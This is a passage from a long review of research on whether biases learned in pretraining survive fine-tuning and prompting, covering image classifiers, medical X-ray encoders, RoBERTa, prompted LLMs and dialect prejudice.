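If the linear argument carries over, a model can keep a bias through a lot of fine-tuning. Salman and colleagues tested this in 2022 with ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network. They started from models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These models are more likely to answer "tennis ball" when a picture contains a round yellow shape, and "chainlink fence" when it contains a wire-mesh pattern.

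The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, none of them fences or tennis balls. When they pasted the mesh or the yellow disc over the test pictures, the fine-tuned model's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of a model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were spread almost evenly. This happened whether the researchers had retrained only the last layer or the whole network. The biases, which nobody had planted, survived fine-tuning in a different form. The new model had no "fence" class, so the old sensitivity to mesh caused unrelated mistakes that a developer would struggle to trace back to ImageNet.

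A feature can also be absent because a careful team took it out. Using photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Salman and colleagues pretrained a network to tell cats from dogs on data in which the dogs always appeared with people and the cats never did. They then fine-tuned it on 485 cats and 485 dogs with no people in any picture. The result was still highly sensitive to people, with frozen features and with full fine-tuning alike. This is the hospital that removed its drains. (A comparison model that had never seen a person was slightly sensitive too, probably because of other objects that appear alongside people.)

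In a more controlled experiment, the researchers created an artificial bias by adding a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and leaving the labels unchanged. The data for the new tasks contained no squares. The researchers then measured how often adding the square made the final model misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. The square caused extra errors on a range of new tasks. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, although several other network designs were less affected by the square than ResNet-18. Putting the square on more of the source images made the source model more sensitive to it but had no clear effect on the fine-tuned model.

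Finally, the researchers added squares at random to the new training images, across all classes. This removed the bias with full fine-tuning but not with frozen features.

### Why frozen features are harder to correct

Suppose an encoder summarises each X-ray in a single number, adding 2 for a collapsed lung and 3 for a drain. Healthy patients get 0 without a drain and 3 with one, while patients with a collapsed lung get 2 or 5. Any cut-off low enough to flag a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain, at 2, also flags a healthy patient with a drain, at 3. The team would see these errors on balanced data, but no weight it can adjust would fix them. A lookup table could sort the four exact values, but lung edges vary in clarity on real X-rays, so the values overlap and no classifier can fully separate them.

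Mixing two features is harmless if the encoder returns enough numbers to separate them. If it returned a second number that mixed the features in a different proportion, a classifier could combine the two numbers to cancel out the drain. Whether real representations allow this has to be tested experimentally.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. The label was the subject of the photograph, but in the training data the digit also helped predict it. To measure what a network relied on, they replaced either the digit or the photograph and compared how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 81.6%, still well below the 95.6% for a network trained on data without the correlation.

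Chew and Wang traced most of the shortfall to one step. Just before the final representation, many image networks average each feature over all positions in the picture, which blends the digit's half with the photograph's half. When they replaced the plain average with a trainable weighting of positions and retrained it on the balanced data, the figure rose to 95.2%. The two features were still separate in the network before the averaging step. A team that receives only the finished representation, as users of Google's early X-ray model did, cannot make this change because the averaging has already been done.

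Many teams now compromise by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged and training small modules added to them. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, tried this on three versions of CLIP that different developers had trained on different web data. The bias they studied was uneven accuracy across categories of places, not groups of people. Before adaptation, two versions differed by 10 to 12 percentage points on a typical category. After adaptation to the same photographs, they still differed by 3.0 to 3.6 points. A standard correction for rare categories in the new data made that data's own imbalance much less harmful, but left the versions 3.3 to 3.9 points apart. The correction is based on the category counts in the new data, whereas the inherited imbalance comes from pretraining.

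A frozen encoder doesn't always pass its bias on, however. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) connected each of ten CLIP models to the same language model and kept both frozen. They trained only a small connector between the two, first on more than half a million captioned images and then on question-answering data. In 28 comparisons of upstream and downstream bias, they found no statistically significant correlation. The average similarity between the systems' representations also rose from 0.94 to 0.99. Ramos and colleagues argue that the connectors all learned to fit the same language model, which removed most of the differences between the encoders.

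That evidence is weaker than it looks. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and the strongest was 0.61. Correlating across models also can't detect a bias that they all share to the same degree. If all ten had learned the same stereotype from similar web data and passed it on, this test would have missed it.

### How much better fine-tuning data can fix

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and asked how much a team could achieve by changing only its fine-tuning data. They studied two notions of bias, spurious correlation and underrepresentation.

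To test spurious correlation, they used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "blond hair" and "eye bags". They measured bias as the gap in false positive rates between women and men, for instance how much more often the model wrongly reported eye bags on men. They pretrained one network to recognise gender, so that its features were strongly gendered, and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 11 new labels, using 1,024 images per label. The gendered network ended up the most biased on four of the labels, but on the other seven at least one other network was as biased or more so.

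Inherited bias mattered most when the label was strongly correlated with gender in the new data and harder to see than gender. It faded with more data. The gendered and ordinary starting points gave similar gaps once there were about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. But on a deliberately skewed version of MS-COCO, going from 1,000 to 10,000 images widened the difference between the starting points, probably because the shortcut still worked on the new data.

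Next, the researchers changed the mix of the fine-tuning data. In the eye-bag task, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and MoCo, a widely used pretrained model, had the highest accuracy but also the largest gap. They raised the women's share by either using different images or giving more weight to some of the existing ones. AUC in the table is the probability that the model ranks a random face with eye bags above a random face without them.

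| Women among people with eye bags | AUC, different images | Gap, different images | AUC, reweighted images | Gap, reweighted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points | 0.89 | 45 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points | 0.89 | 34 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points | 0.86 | 17 points |

Raising the share from 20% to 30% removed about two fifths of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40% nearly closed the gap but lowered AUC by three points. Reweighting needs no new photographs but was about half as effective at 30%. For recognising chairs in MS-COCO, a similar change reduced a much smaller gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 without lowering AUC. With only 128 images, stronger changes to the data were necessary.

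Underrepresentation here means that the pretrained model has seen only one version of something, such as soap in pump bottles but never in bars. Wang and Russakovsky simulated this with pairs of face labels, for example by treating blond and brown hair as two versions of "light hair". Pretraining on the wrong version lowered AUC on the other by 0.124 after fine-tuning on 128 images, and by 0.036 after fine-tuning on 1,024. Raising the neglected version's share of the positive examples from 10% to 30% offset the effect of pretraining on the wrong version in 6 of 12 pairs with 128 images, and in 8 of 12 with 1,024.

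They found the same on Dollar Street, a collection of pictures of household objects from homes across the world at different income levels. The fine-tuning set had 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from MS-COCO, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions. After fine-tuning, an ImageNet model had the right object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, against 13.1% for a model pretrained on more geographically diverse pictures. Raising Dollar Street's share to 20%, which takes about 13 more of its photographs, brought the ImageNet model to 21.7%. The choice of pretrained model still matters, since the diverse model would presumably have gained from those photographs too, but almost any team can find 13 photographs, including the large majority that couldn't change a pretraining dataset.

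Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that, for classifying hair colour, fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 carefully balanced faces made it more robust than fine-tuning it on the whole of CelebA. The pretrained model already handled variety in faces, so the new data only had to be free of the misleading correlation.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent biases because they froze layers. This explanation fits the yellow square bias, which balanced data removed only when every layer could change, but not the fence and dog experiments, where the bias also survived full fine-tuning. The new data in those experiments contained no examples of the feature, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's data always included both men and women.

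The hardest case to reconcile is an experiment on age. Salman and colleagues pretrained one network to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They pretrained a second network on 2,500 of each group. They then fine-tuned both on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young. In one version all the faces were women, in another 80% were, and in a third men and women were equally common in each age group. In all three, the network pretrained on the skewed data remained more sensitive to gender than the other, even when fine-tuning updated every layer.

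This bias survived full fine-tuning on a large, balanced set of new data. One likely reason is that the task had not changed. The network had already learned features that combined age with gender, and those features still worked fairly well on the new data, so training had little error left to correct. By contrast, Wang and Russakovsky's gendered network had learned to recognise gender and then had to learn something else. The two teams also set different standards. Salman and colleagues counted any extra sensitivity, compared with a clean starting point, as bias transfer, while Wang and Russakovsky asked whether a team could shrink the gap a lot without losing much accuracy. A gap can therefore shrink enough to meet Wang and Russakovsky's standard and still count as bias transfer under Salman and colleagues' standard.

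More recent results are mixed. *SWiFT* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on balanced data narrowed the gaps between groups on some datasets but made the model less fair on others. Retraining only the last layer often did better, but it failed where the useful features weren't already separate from the biased ones. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares models that started from ImageNet weights with models trained from scratch. The pretrained models were more accurate, including for the worst-served groups, but the gaps between groups were not consistently smaller.

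Pretraining can also widen accuracy gaps between groups when nobody has planted a bias. In *Transfer Learning Can Introduce Bias*, Salmani and Lewis adapted an ImageNet model to detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Its accuracy differed more by sex and age than that of almost equally accurate models trained from scratch. ImageNet contains no task resembling this one, so the model can't have carried over a bias about Alzheimer's. The gap arose from combining the pretrained features with the new data, so testing the pretrained model alone would not have revealed it.

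### Knowing what to balance

To balance gender, Wang and Russakovsky needed to know that gender was the problem and to have a gender label for every face. A team that adapts an ImageNet model wouldn't know to do the same for wire mesh. The same shortcut may even help predict the labels in the team's own data, in which case fine-tuning makes the problem worse. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model with a component that responds to the markings in the corners of images. It responded to them on 123 test images before fine-tuning, on 122 of those after fine-tuning of the last two layers, and on 121 after full fine-tuning. Hospitals annotate their X-rays consistently, so the markings also helped predict the labels in the new data.

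Some methods use a language model to guess the unwanted features and remove them from a frozen representation. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several on pictures of two types of car. In the training data, each type usually appeared against a certain background and beside a certain object. A plain classifier on CLIP's frozen features was right 81% of the time overall, but only 39% in the worst group when both cues were misleading. After one of the methods, PRISM, removed the guessed features, that figure fell to 3%. Giving PRISM the true features raised it only to 18%.

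The probable cause is that CLIP represents the background and object cues in overlapping ways. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58, where 0 would mean they were independent. Removing one cue leaves part of the other for the classifier to use, and removing both can also remove information about the car.

Mertia and colleagues then found the shortcuts, without naming them, by looking for pairs of pictures that had different labels but that CLIP placed unusually close together. In 95% of these pairs, the two pictures shared the background, the object or both, compared with 18% of all pairs with different labels. They trained a linear adjustment that pushed such pairs apart and pulled dissimilar pictures with the same label together. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 39% to 81% with the encoder still frozen, so in this case the encoder's output still contained the useful information,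 and the difficulty was in finding it.

The method still depends on examples that break the pattern. Mertia and colleagues trained models to judge age from faces, varying the share of training images that went against a misleading demographic cue. With 0.5% of such images, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 78% for a plain classifier and 84% for their method. With 5%, it was 92% and 96%. The extra counterexamples raised the plain classifier's accuracy by 14 points, more than twice the 6 points gained by using their method at 0.5%.

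## Do language models carry stereotypes into the tasks they are given?

Research on language models gives conflicting answers. In 2022, Steed and colleagues found that reducing a model's stereotypes before fine-tuning did little to change its behaviour afterwards. In 2025, Sivakumar and colleagues found that stereotypes carried over strongly into the answers of models they adapted by prompting. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the two teams adapted their models and measured bias.

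### Fine-tuning RoBERTa

Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa, which has 125 million weights, for two tasks. One was the occupation task described earlier, with more than 400,000 online biographies. The other was to flag toxic comments in a set of nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For toxicity, downstream bias meant wrongly flagging harmless comments more often when they mentioned a particular group. The researchers checked 50 group terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". To measure upstream bias, they had RoBERTa fill in a blank in short sentences about people from each group and scored how negative its 20 most likely words were.

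They then altered the model before fine-tuning. They added random noise to its word embeddings, or applied SentDebias, a method that estimates which direction in the embeddings carries the bias and subtracts it. In the most drastic change, they skipped pretraining and started from random weights.

For occupations, the downstream bias hardly changed. Surgeons with he/him pronouns kept their 1.3-fold advantage however strongly the researchers applied SentDebias. Before fine-tuning, the biases of the version without pretraining were almost uncorrelated with RoBERTa's (−0.08). After fine-tuning, the correlation across the 28 occupations was 0.93, so the version without pretraining had learned the same disparities from the biographies alone. For toxicity, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest ones, such as the bias against comments containing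 "gay".

Before any of these changes, upstream and downstream bias did correlate, at 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across group terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common source, since web pages and online biographies reflect the same culture. They tested this with a regression, which estimates how downstream bias varies with one quantity while the others stay fixed:

$$\log(\text{downstream bias}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{upstream bias} + \beta_2 \times \text{data bias} + \text{controls}$$

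For occupations, the data bias is the share of biographies with she/her pronouns. For toxicity, it is the share of a group's mentions that human annotators labelled toxic.

| Task | Versions of RoBERTa | Coefficient on upstream bias (β₁) | Coefficient on data bias (β₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Unaltered | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Occupation | All pretrained versions | −0.018 | 0.633 |
| Toxicity | Unaltered | 0.591 | 0.650 |
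| Toxicity | All pretrained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 |

The coefficients within a row have different units, so they can't be compared directly. Across all the pretrained versions, reducing the upstream link between "nurse" and "she" by as much as SentDebias did is associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio of true positive rates. Raising the share of she/her biographies in an occupation by ten percentage points is associated with a 6.5% change. For toxicity, a one-standard-deviation difference in upstream negativity is associated with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and a ten-percentage-point increase in toxic mentions with a 6.3% higher rate.

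Steed and colleagues conclude that bias in the fine-tuning data explains most of the downstream bias. Their results for occupations support this better than their results for toxicity. In the unaltered occupation model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation in downstream bias. Adding the share of she/her biographies to the regression raised the explained variation to 50% and turned the upstream coefficient from slightly positive to slightly negative. For toxicity, the upstream coefficient stayed at 0.57 when the researchers added a term for toxic mentions in the fine-tuning data, so RoBERTa's negative associations with a group still predicted false alarms about that group.

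### Why cleaning the fine-tuning data did not work either

If the fine-tuning data cause the bias, changing them should reduce it. Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, but the resulting biases were about as large as the original ones and had a correlation of 0.94 with them. The share of she/her biographies is a good predictor of the bias but not its cause. Wang and Russakovsky had more success with photographs, where changing the mix of images removed much of the gap between men and women. Balancing the biographies may have failed because it changes their number without changing their content. If female surgeons describe their work differently from male surgeons, they still do so in a balanced set.

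For toxicity, the researchers removed comments that mentioned the group terms, then trained classifiers with and without pretraining. The table shows how closely each classifier's biases across the 50 terms matched those of the original.

| | Group terms left in the fine-tuning data | All comments with group terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 (the original) | 0.93 |
| Not pretrained | 0.64 | 0.09 |

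The original pattern disappeared only when the researchers took away both the pretraining and the comments. Either one was enough to produce much of it. This explains why interventions at a single stage look futile, and it means that the failure of an upstream remedy doesn't show that pretraining is harmless. (The versions without pretraining were also much worse classifiers, with an accuracy of 67% against 94% when the comments were left in. But that handicap did not prevent a correlation of 0.64.)

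The pretrained classifier labelled a text containing only the word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa had learned the word's use as an insult on the web. Fine-tuning can do little to correct this if its data never contain the word, as the linear argument in the previous section predicts.

### Upstream changes that carried over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about upstream remedies. They also used RoBERTa, but reduced its bias during an extra round of fine-tuning, in which they trained it to detect hate speech and penalised it for relying on group terms. They measured this reliance by how much the model's prediction changed when they deleted the term. They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the encoder on another dataset without further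 bias mitigation.

The table gives a bias score for detectors of hate speech on Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The score is the sum of the gaps between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate on a set of test sentences, so lower is better.

| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| First trained on the other dataset, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
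| First trained on the other dataset, with the penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Penalty during the final fine-tuning | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra hate-speech data. The penalty lowered the score by less than two more points in both cases, which is within the variation between runs. Its effect is clearer in a simpler test, where the two rounds used separate halves of the Gab dataset. In that test, the score was 10.0 with the penalty in the first round, compared with 17.7 without it.

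Applying the penalty in the final round reduced bias much more, but it can make the detector worse. On Gab, it lowered the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 49.6 to 43.4. Training on the other dataset with the penalty left F1 at 49.9.

The approach failed when the tasks differed more. Jin and colleagues reduced gender bias while training a model on occupations, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The model's scores on stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences differed by 9.3 points, compared with 10.5 after occupation training without bias reduction and 8.0 with no occupation training.

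The results of Jin and colleagues are compatible with those of Steed and colleagues, because the methods they tested differ. SentDebias, which Steed and colleagues tested, subtracts a direction from the embeddings, and the model can relearn the association during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder on a task close to the final one until it could do the task without relying on group terms. The influence of those terms then stayed small throughout the next round of training.

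In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues changed the pretraining data instead. They continued RoBERTa's pretraining on text from left-leaning or right-leaning news sites or Reddit forums, with hate speech filtered out. They then fine-tuned each version as a detector on the same data with the same settings, so differences between the detectors should come from the partisan text or from chance variation between runs.

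The extra text changed how the models responded to a 62-statement political questionnaire. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, on a scale from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), but most other shifts were small. Critics of the questionnaire object to its vague statements and unclear scoring. After fine-tuning, the versions had almost the same overall accuracy at detecting hate speech. The table shows their detection scores by targeted group.

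| Extra pretraining text | Black people | LGBTQ+ people | Women | Men | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning news | 89.9 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Left-leaning Reddit | 89.8 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| Right-leaning news | 88.8 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Right-leaning Reddit | 88.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 83.7 | 86.9 |

Both left-leaning versions were one to two points better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues also report that right-leaning versions were better at detecting hate speech against men and white people, but the pattern is not consistent for men, where one right-leaning version scored highest and the other lowest. When detecting misinformation, the versions were stricter with outlets of the opposite political leaning. Training on right-leaning Reddit text also lowered overall accuracy on that task from 88.8% to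 86.0%.

So a skew in pretraining can survive fine-tuning on tens of thousands of examples, though most of the resulting differences here were only a point or two. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) likewise found, in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, that the changes they tried in text summarisation did not alter the types of bias that appeared.

### Prompting leaves the pattern in place

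Most people who use a language model today write prompts and never fine-tune it. Sivakumar and colleagues tested four open, post-trained models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The models had to identify whom a pronoun refers to in 3,160 sentences from the WinoBias benchmark. Half the sentences are ambiguous, like "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was late", and half have one correct reading, like "The carpenter phoned the nurse and thanked her".

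The bias for an occupation is again how much more often the model picks it with a male pronoun than with a female one. The model's overall bias is the average size of this difference over 40 occupations. The researchers calculated this first from the model's plain continuation of the text (upstream) and then from its answers to multiple-choice questions (downstream). "Zero-shot" prompts contained no worked examples, and "few-shot" prompts contained three.

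| Model | Upstream | Zero-shot prompt | Few-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.87 points | 27.79 | 25.72 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.96 | 9.88 | 11.18 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.46 | 28.23 | 27.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.06 | – | 29.15 |

(The paper gives Mistral the same zero-shot figures as Llama 3 8B in every column, probably by mistake, so the table omits that value.)

In every model, the upstream and prompted biases had a correlation of at least 0.94 across occupations, and at least 0.97 when the models were asked to reason step by step. On a separate question-answering test, the minimum correlation was 0.98 for age and 0.99 for socioeconomic status, but only 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

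The correlation can be high even when bias falls sharply. In Llama 3 70B, a zero-shot prompt cut the average bias from 21.96 to 9.88 points, while the correlation was 0.94. Correlation compares the pattern of bias across occupations and ignores its size. If a prompt reduced a model's biases for four occupations from 40, 20, −20 and −40 points to 4, 2, −2 and −4, the average bias would fall by 90%, but the correlation would be exactly 1.

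How much harm a bias does depends on the task as well as the size of the bias. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama 3 70B had a bias of 17.09 points on ambiguous sentences, where either answer is possible, and 2.67 on clear ones. On the clear sentences, it was right 99% of the time when the answer fitted the stereotype and 97% when it didn't. For Llama 3 8B the figures were 98% and 91%, a more serious gap. Someone using the larger model to read clear text would rarely notice the bias, but a task that requires guesses about people could expose it.

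The correlation also does not show that one bias causes the other. The upstream and downstream tests used the same sentences and weights, so a high correlation mainly shows that a model's associations are stable when the question changes format. To test for causation, researchers need to alter the association and check whether the answers change. Sivakumar and colleagues began to do this by adjusting a few of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. This partly reduced the bias, but they present the work as exploratory.

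They also tried to remove the bias with better prompts. For Llama 3 8B, 100 worked examples that contradicted stereotypes, with the most biased occupations appearing most often, reduced the average bias from 27.79 to 15.13 points, but the correlation was still 0.91. Asking the model to explain and correct its own stereotypes made the bias slightly worse.

Two methods worked much better on this model. The first had it answer with neutral placeholders before restoring the original words. This cut the bias to 5.67 points and the correlation to 0.69, but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The second put counter-stereotypes in the prompt, such as a statement that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, and cut the bias to 9.33 points. Irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" did not reduce the bias in this way.

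Neither method worked across all four models. With placeholders, the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above in three of the four. Counter-stereotypes worded as applying to "all" people in an occupation left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon and pushed it to −0.80 in Llama 3 70B, which means that Llama 3 70B now had the opposite stereotypes, and that is also unfair. With the same wording, Llama 3 8B was right on 95% of anti-stereotyped sentences but only 80% of stereotyped ones.

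### What post-training adds

A prompted model usually reflects both pretraining and post-training. Sivakumar and colleagues compared the gender biases of the raw and post-trained versions of two models and found a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Post-training reduced the average bias a little, from 40.87 to 34.06 points in Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 in Falcon. This fits the checkpoint study by Yahia and colleagues, in which the associations formed early and outlasted post-training.

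In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning. They finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of example instructions and answers, using three random seeds for each combination. They then tested for 32 biases, most of them cognitive biases like those psychologists study in people, such as anchoring, in which mentioning an irrelevant number shifts an estimate. The tests covered stereotyping, but most had nothing to do with social groups.

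Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models trained on the same instruction data, the reverse of what we would expect if the instruction data created the biases. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and around 0 for groups that overlap. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on two instruction collections showed the same pattern.

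A score of 0.104 is still low, so the groups overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. It is therefore stronger evidence about the effect of the choice of base model than about the effect of pretraining data.

Testing a model before instruction training may miss biases that appear afterward. On a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, the raw models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions kept the direction associated with their base model, so the base model apparently determined the direction of the bias.

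### Prejudice triggered by dialect

Post-training can also change what a model says about a group without changing its other judgements about the group's members. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested this with African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. They gave language models a text such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" or its equivalent in standard American English and asked, without mentioning race, what a person who says this tends to be like.

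In tests of 12 versions of five language models, up to GPT-4, the models linked African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid" and with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They sentenced defendants guilty of murder to death in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

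When the prompt named African Americans openly, GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's ratings of its answers, to see the effect of this extra training. They scored how favourable the models' descriptions were on a scale from −2 to 2. The score for openly named African Americans rose from 0.22 with GPT-3 to 1.05 with GPT-3.5. The score for speakers of African American English changed from −1.15 to −1.03, which is within the margin of error. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. A developer who tested only with explicit mentions of race would have concluded that the prejudice was shrinking.

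Tests of later models have found similar prejudice. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets in each pair had the same meaning, but those in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap grew when the models saw both tweets together. This matters for recruitment, where software often ranks candidates against each other. Naming the dialects widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found that naming the group made models more favourable. Fine-tuning a model to give both tweets the same score reduced the gap on some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons.

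The prejudice also affects how models write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six post-trained open models with 14 to 70 billion weights favoured standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models do write in the dialect, they underuse its grammar and produce stereotyped content in a very positive tone. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models refused requests written in dialect less often than requests from users who said they were Black, but gave the dialect users more negative content on sensitive topics.

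The exact figures may not apply to the leading assistants of late 2026, because all these models are older or smaller. The origin of the prejudice is also uncertain. Hofmann and colleagues suggest it comes from the web text used in pretraining, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect, but they did not test this. Post-training may also contribute. Haq and Saldías cite work by Mire and colleagues on reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training. Those models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and tended to favour standard English.

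### Which differences explain the conflict

The method of adaptation probably matters most. Steed and colleagues updated all of RoBERTa's weights using hundreds of thousands of labelled biographies, which contained the same gender patterns as the web. Fine-tuning could therefore recreate the bias whether or not the starting model had it. A prompt changes no weights, and even Sivakumar and colleagues' longest prompts held only 100 worked examples, so a prompted model's output depends much more on the associations the model already has. Teams that fine-tune on plenty of data should therefore check that data for bias first, while the choice of model matters much more for teams that only write prompts.

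The results differ partly because the studies measured bias differently. Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities with error rates on real biographies, while Sivakumar and colleagues used a single measure on the same sentences, which makes a high correlation much more likely. In 2021, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that upstream measures did not reliably predict bias in applications. In 2022, Delobelle and colleagues attributed conflicting results like these to incompatible measures and the wording of test sentences.

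The type of model is a less convincing explanation. RoBERTa fills in missing words, while the prompted models generate text and are at least 50 times larger. But according to Sivakumar and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found no clear transfer after fine-tuning in either type in 2022. Sivakumar and colleagues attribute this partly to mismatched measures. A direct test would reduce a stereotype in one large model, then prompt it and fine-tune it for the same task, using one measure of bias throughout. None of the experiments described here did this, so they cannot show how much of the conflict comes from how the models were adapted and how much from how bias was measured.

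## What happens when many high-stakes tasks rest on one pretrained model?

A hospital that adopts one pretrained X-ray encoder can build many tools on it to detect conditions such as tuberculosis, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. If the encoder represents some patients poorly, the tools may all fail those same patients. Researchers have repeatedly found that medical systems of this kind miss more disease in some groups than in others. It is harder to tell whether the pretrained model causes these gaps, because the hospital's own data and settings can produce them too.

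### Google's early X-ray encoder

In 2023 Glocker and colleagues tested the first version of Google's encoder on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients in the CheXpert collection. They trained three classifiers on the encoder's frozen features and compared them with DenseNet-121, an ordinary image network. DenseNet-121 was also pretrained, on everyday photographs, but training on CheXpert updated all of its layers.

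They first found the main directions along which each model's representations varied, took the three most closely related to disease, and checked whether patient groups were distributed differently along them. They made one comparison by sex and three by race (Asian, Black and White patients) along each direction, for a total of 12 tests per model. Ten tests showed a significant difference for Google's encoder, and four did for the ordinary network.

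These tests don't measure missed disease, so the researchers also calculated each classifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, a score known as Youden's J. For the label "no finding", the classifiers built on Google's encoder scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For fluid around the lungs, they scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These differences are relative, so a score 11% below an average of 0.60 would be about 0.53. The ordinary network had smaller gaps and was more accurate overall.

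Glocker and colleagues concluded that the encoder might be unsafe for clinical use. But their comparison can't show that its pretraining data were at fault. All the ordinary network's weights had been adapted to Stanford's X-rays, while Google's encoder had stayed frozen, which makes a bias harder to correct. More than 700,000 of the roughly 800,000 X-rays used to pretrain that version of the encoder came from India. The researchers thought this might have contributed to the racial gaps, but Google had not published enough detail for them to check.

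### A comparison with radiologists

Yang and colleagues studied CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, which users adapt by prompting. They tested it on five X-ray collections, three from the United States and one each from Spain and Vietnam.

Their main measure of accuracy was the AUC, which here is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero's AUC was between 0.917 and 0.938 for three findings, so it was about as accurate as three board-certified radiologists, or more accurate. But its underdiagnosis gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists' for all three findings. The size of those gaps is uncertain. If Black patients were as rare in this test set as in the whole collection, the test set had only about 36 images of them,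 and fewer showing any one disease.

The larger collections give more reliable estimates. In the Boston archive, CheXzero wrongly reported "no finding" about 20 percentage points more often for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Of the 48 findings Yang and colleagues examined in the Spanish collection, 31 showed a gap of more than 5 points between men and women, and 45 showed a gap of more than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s.

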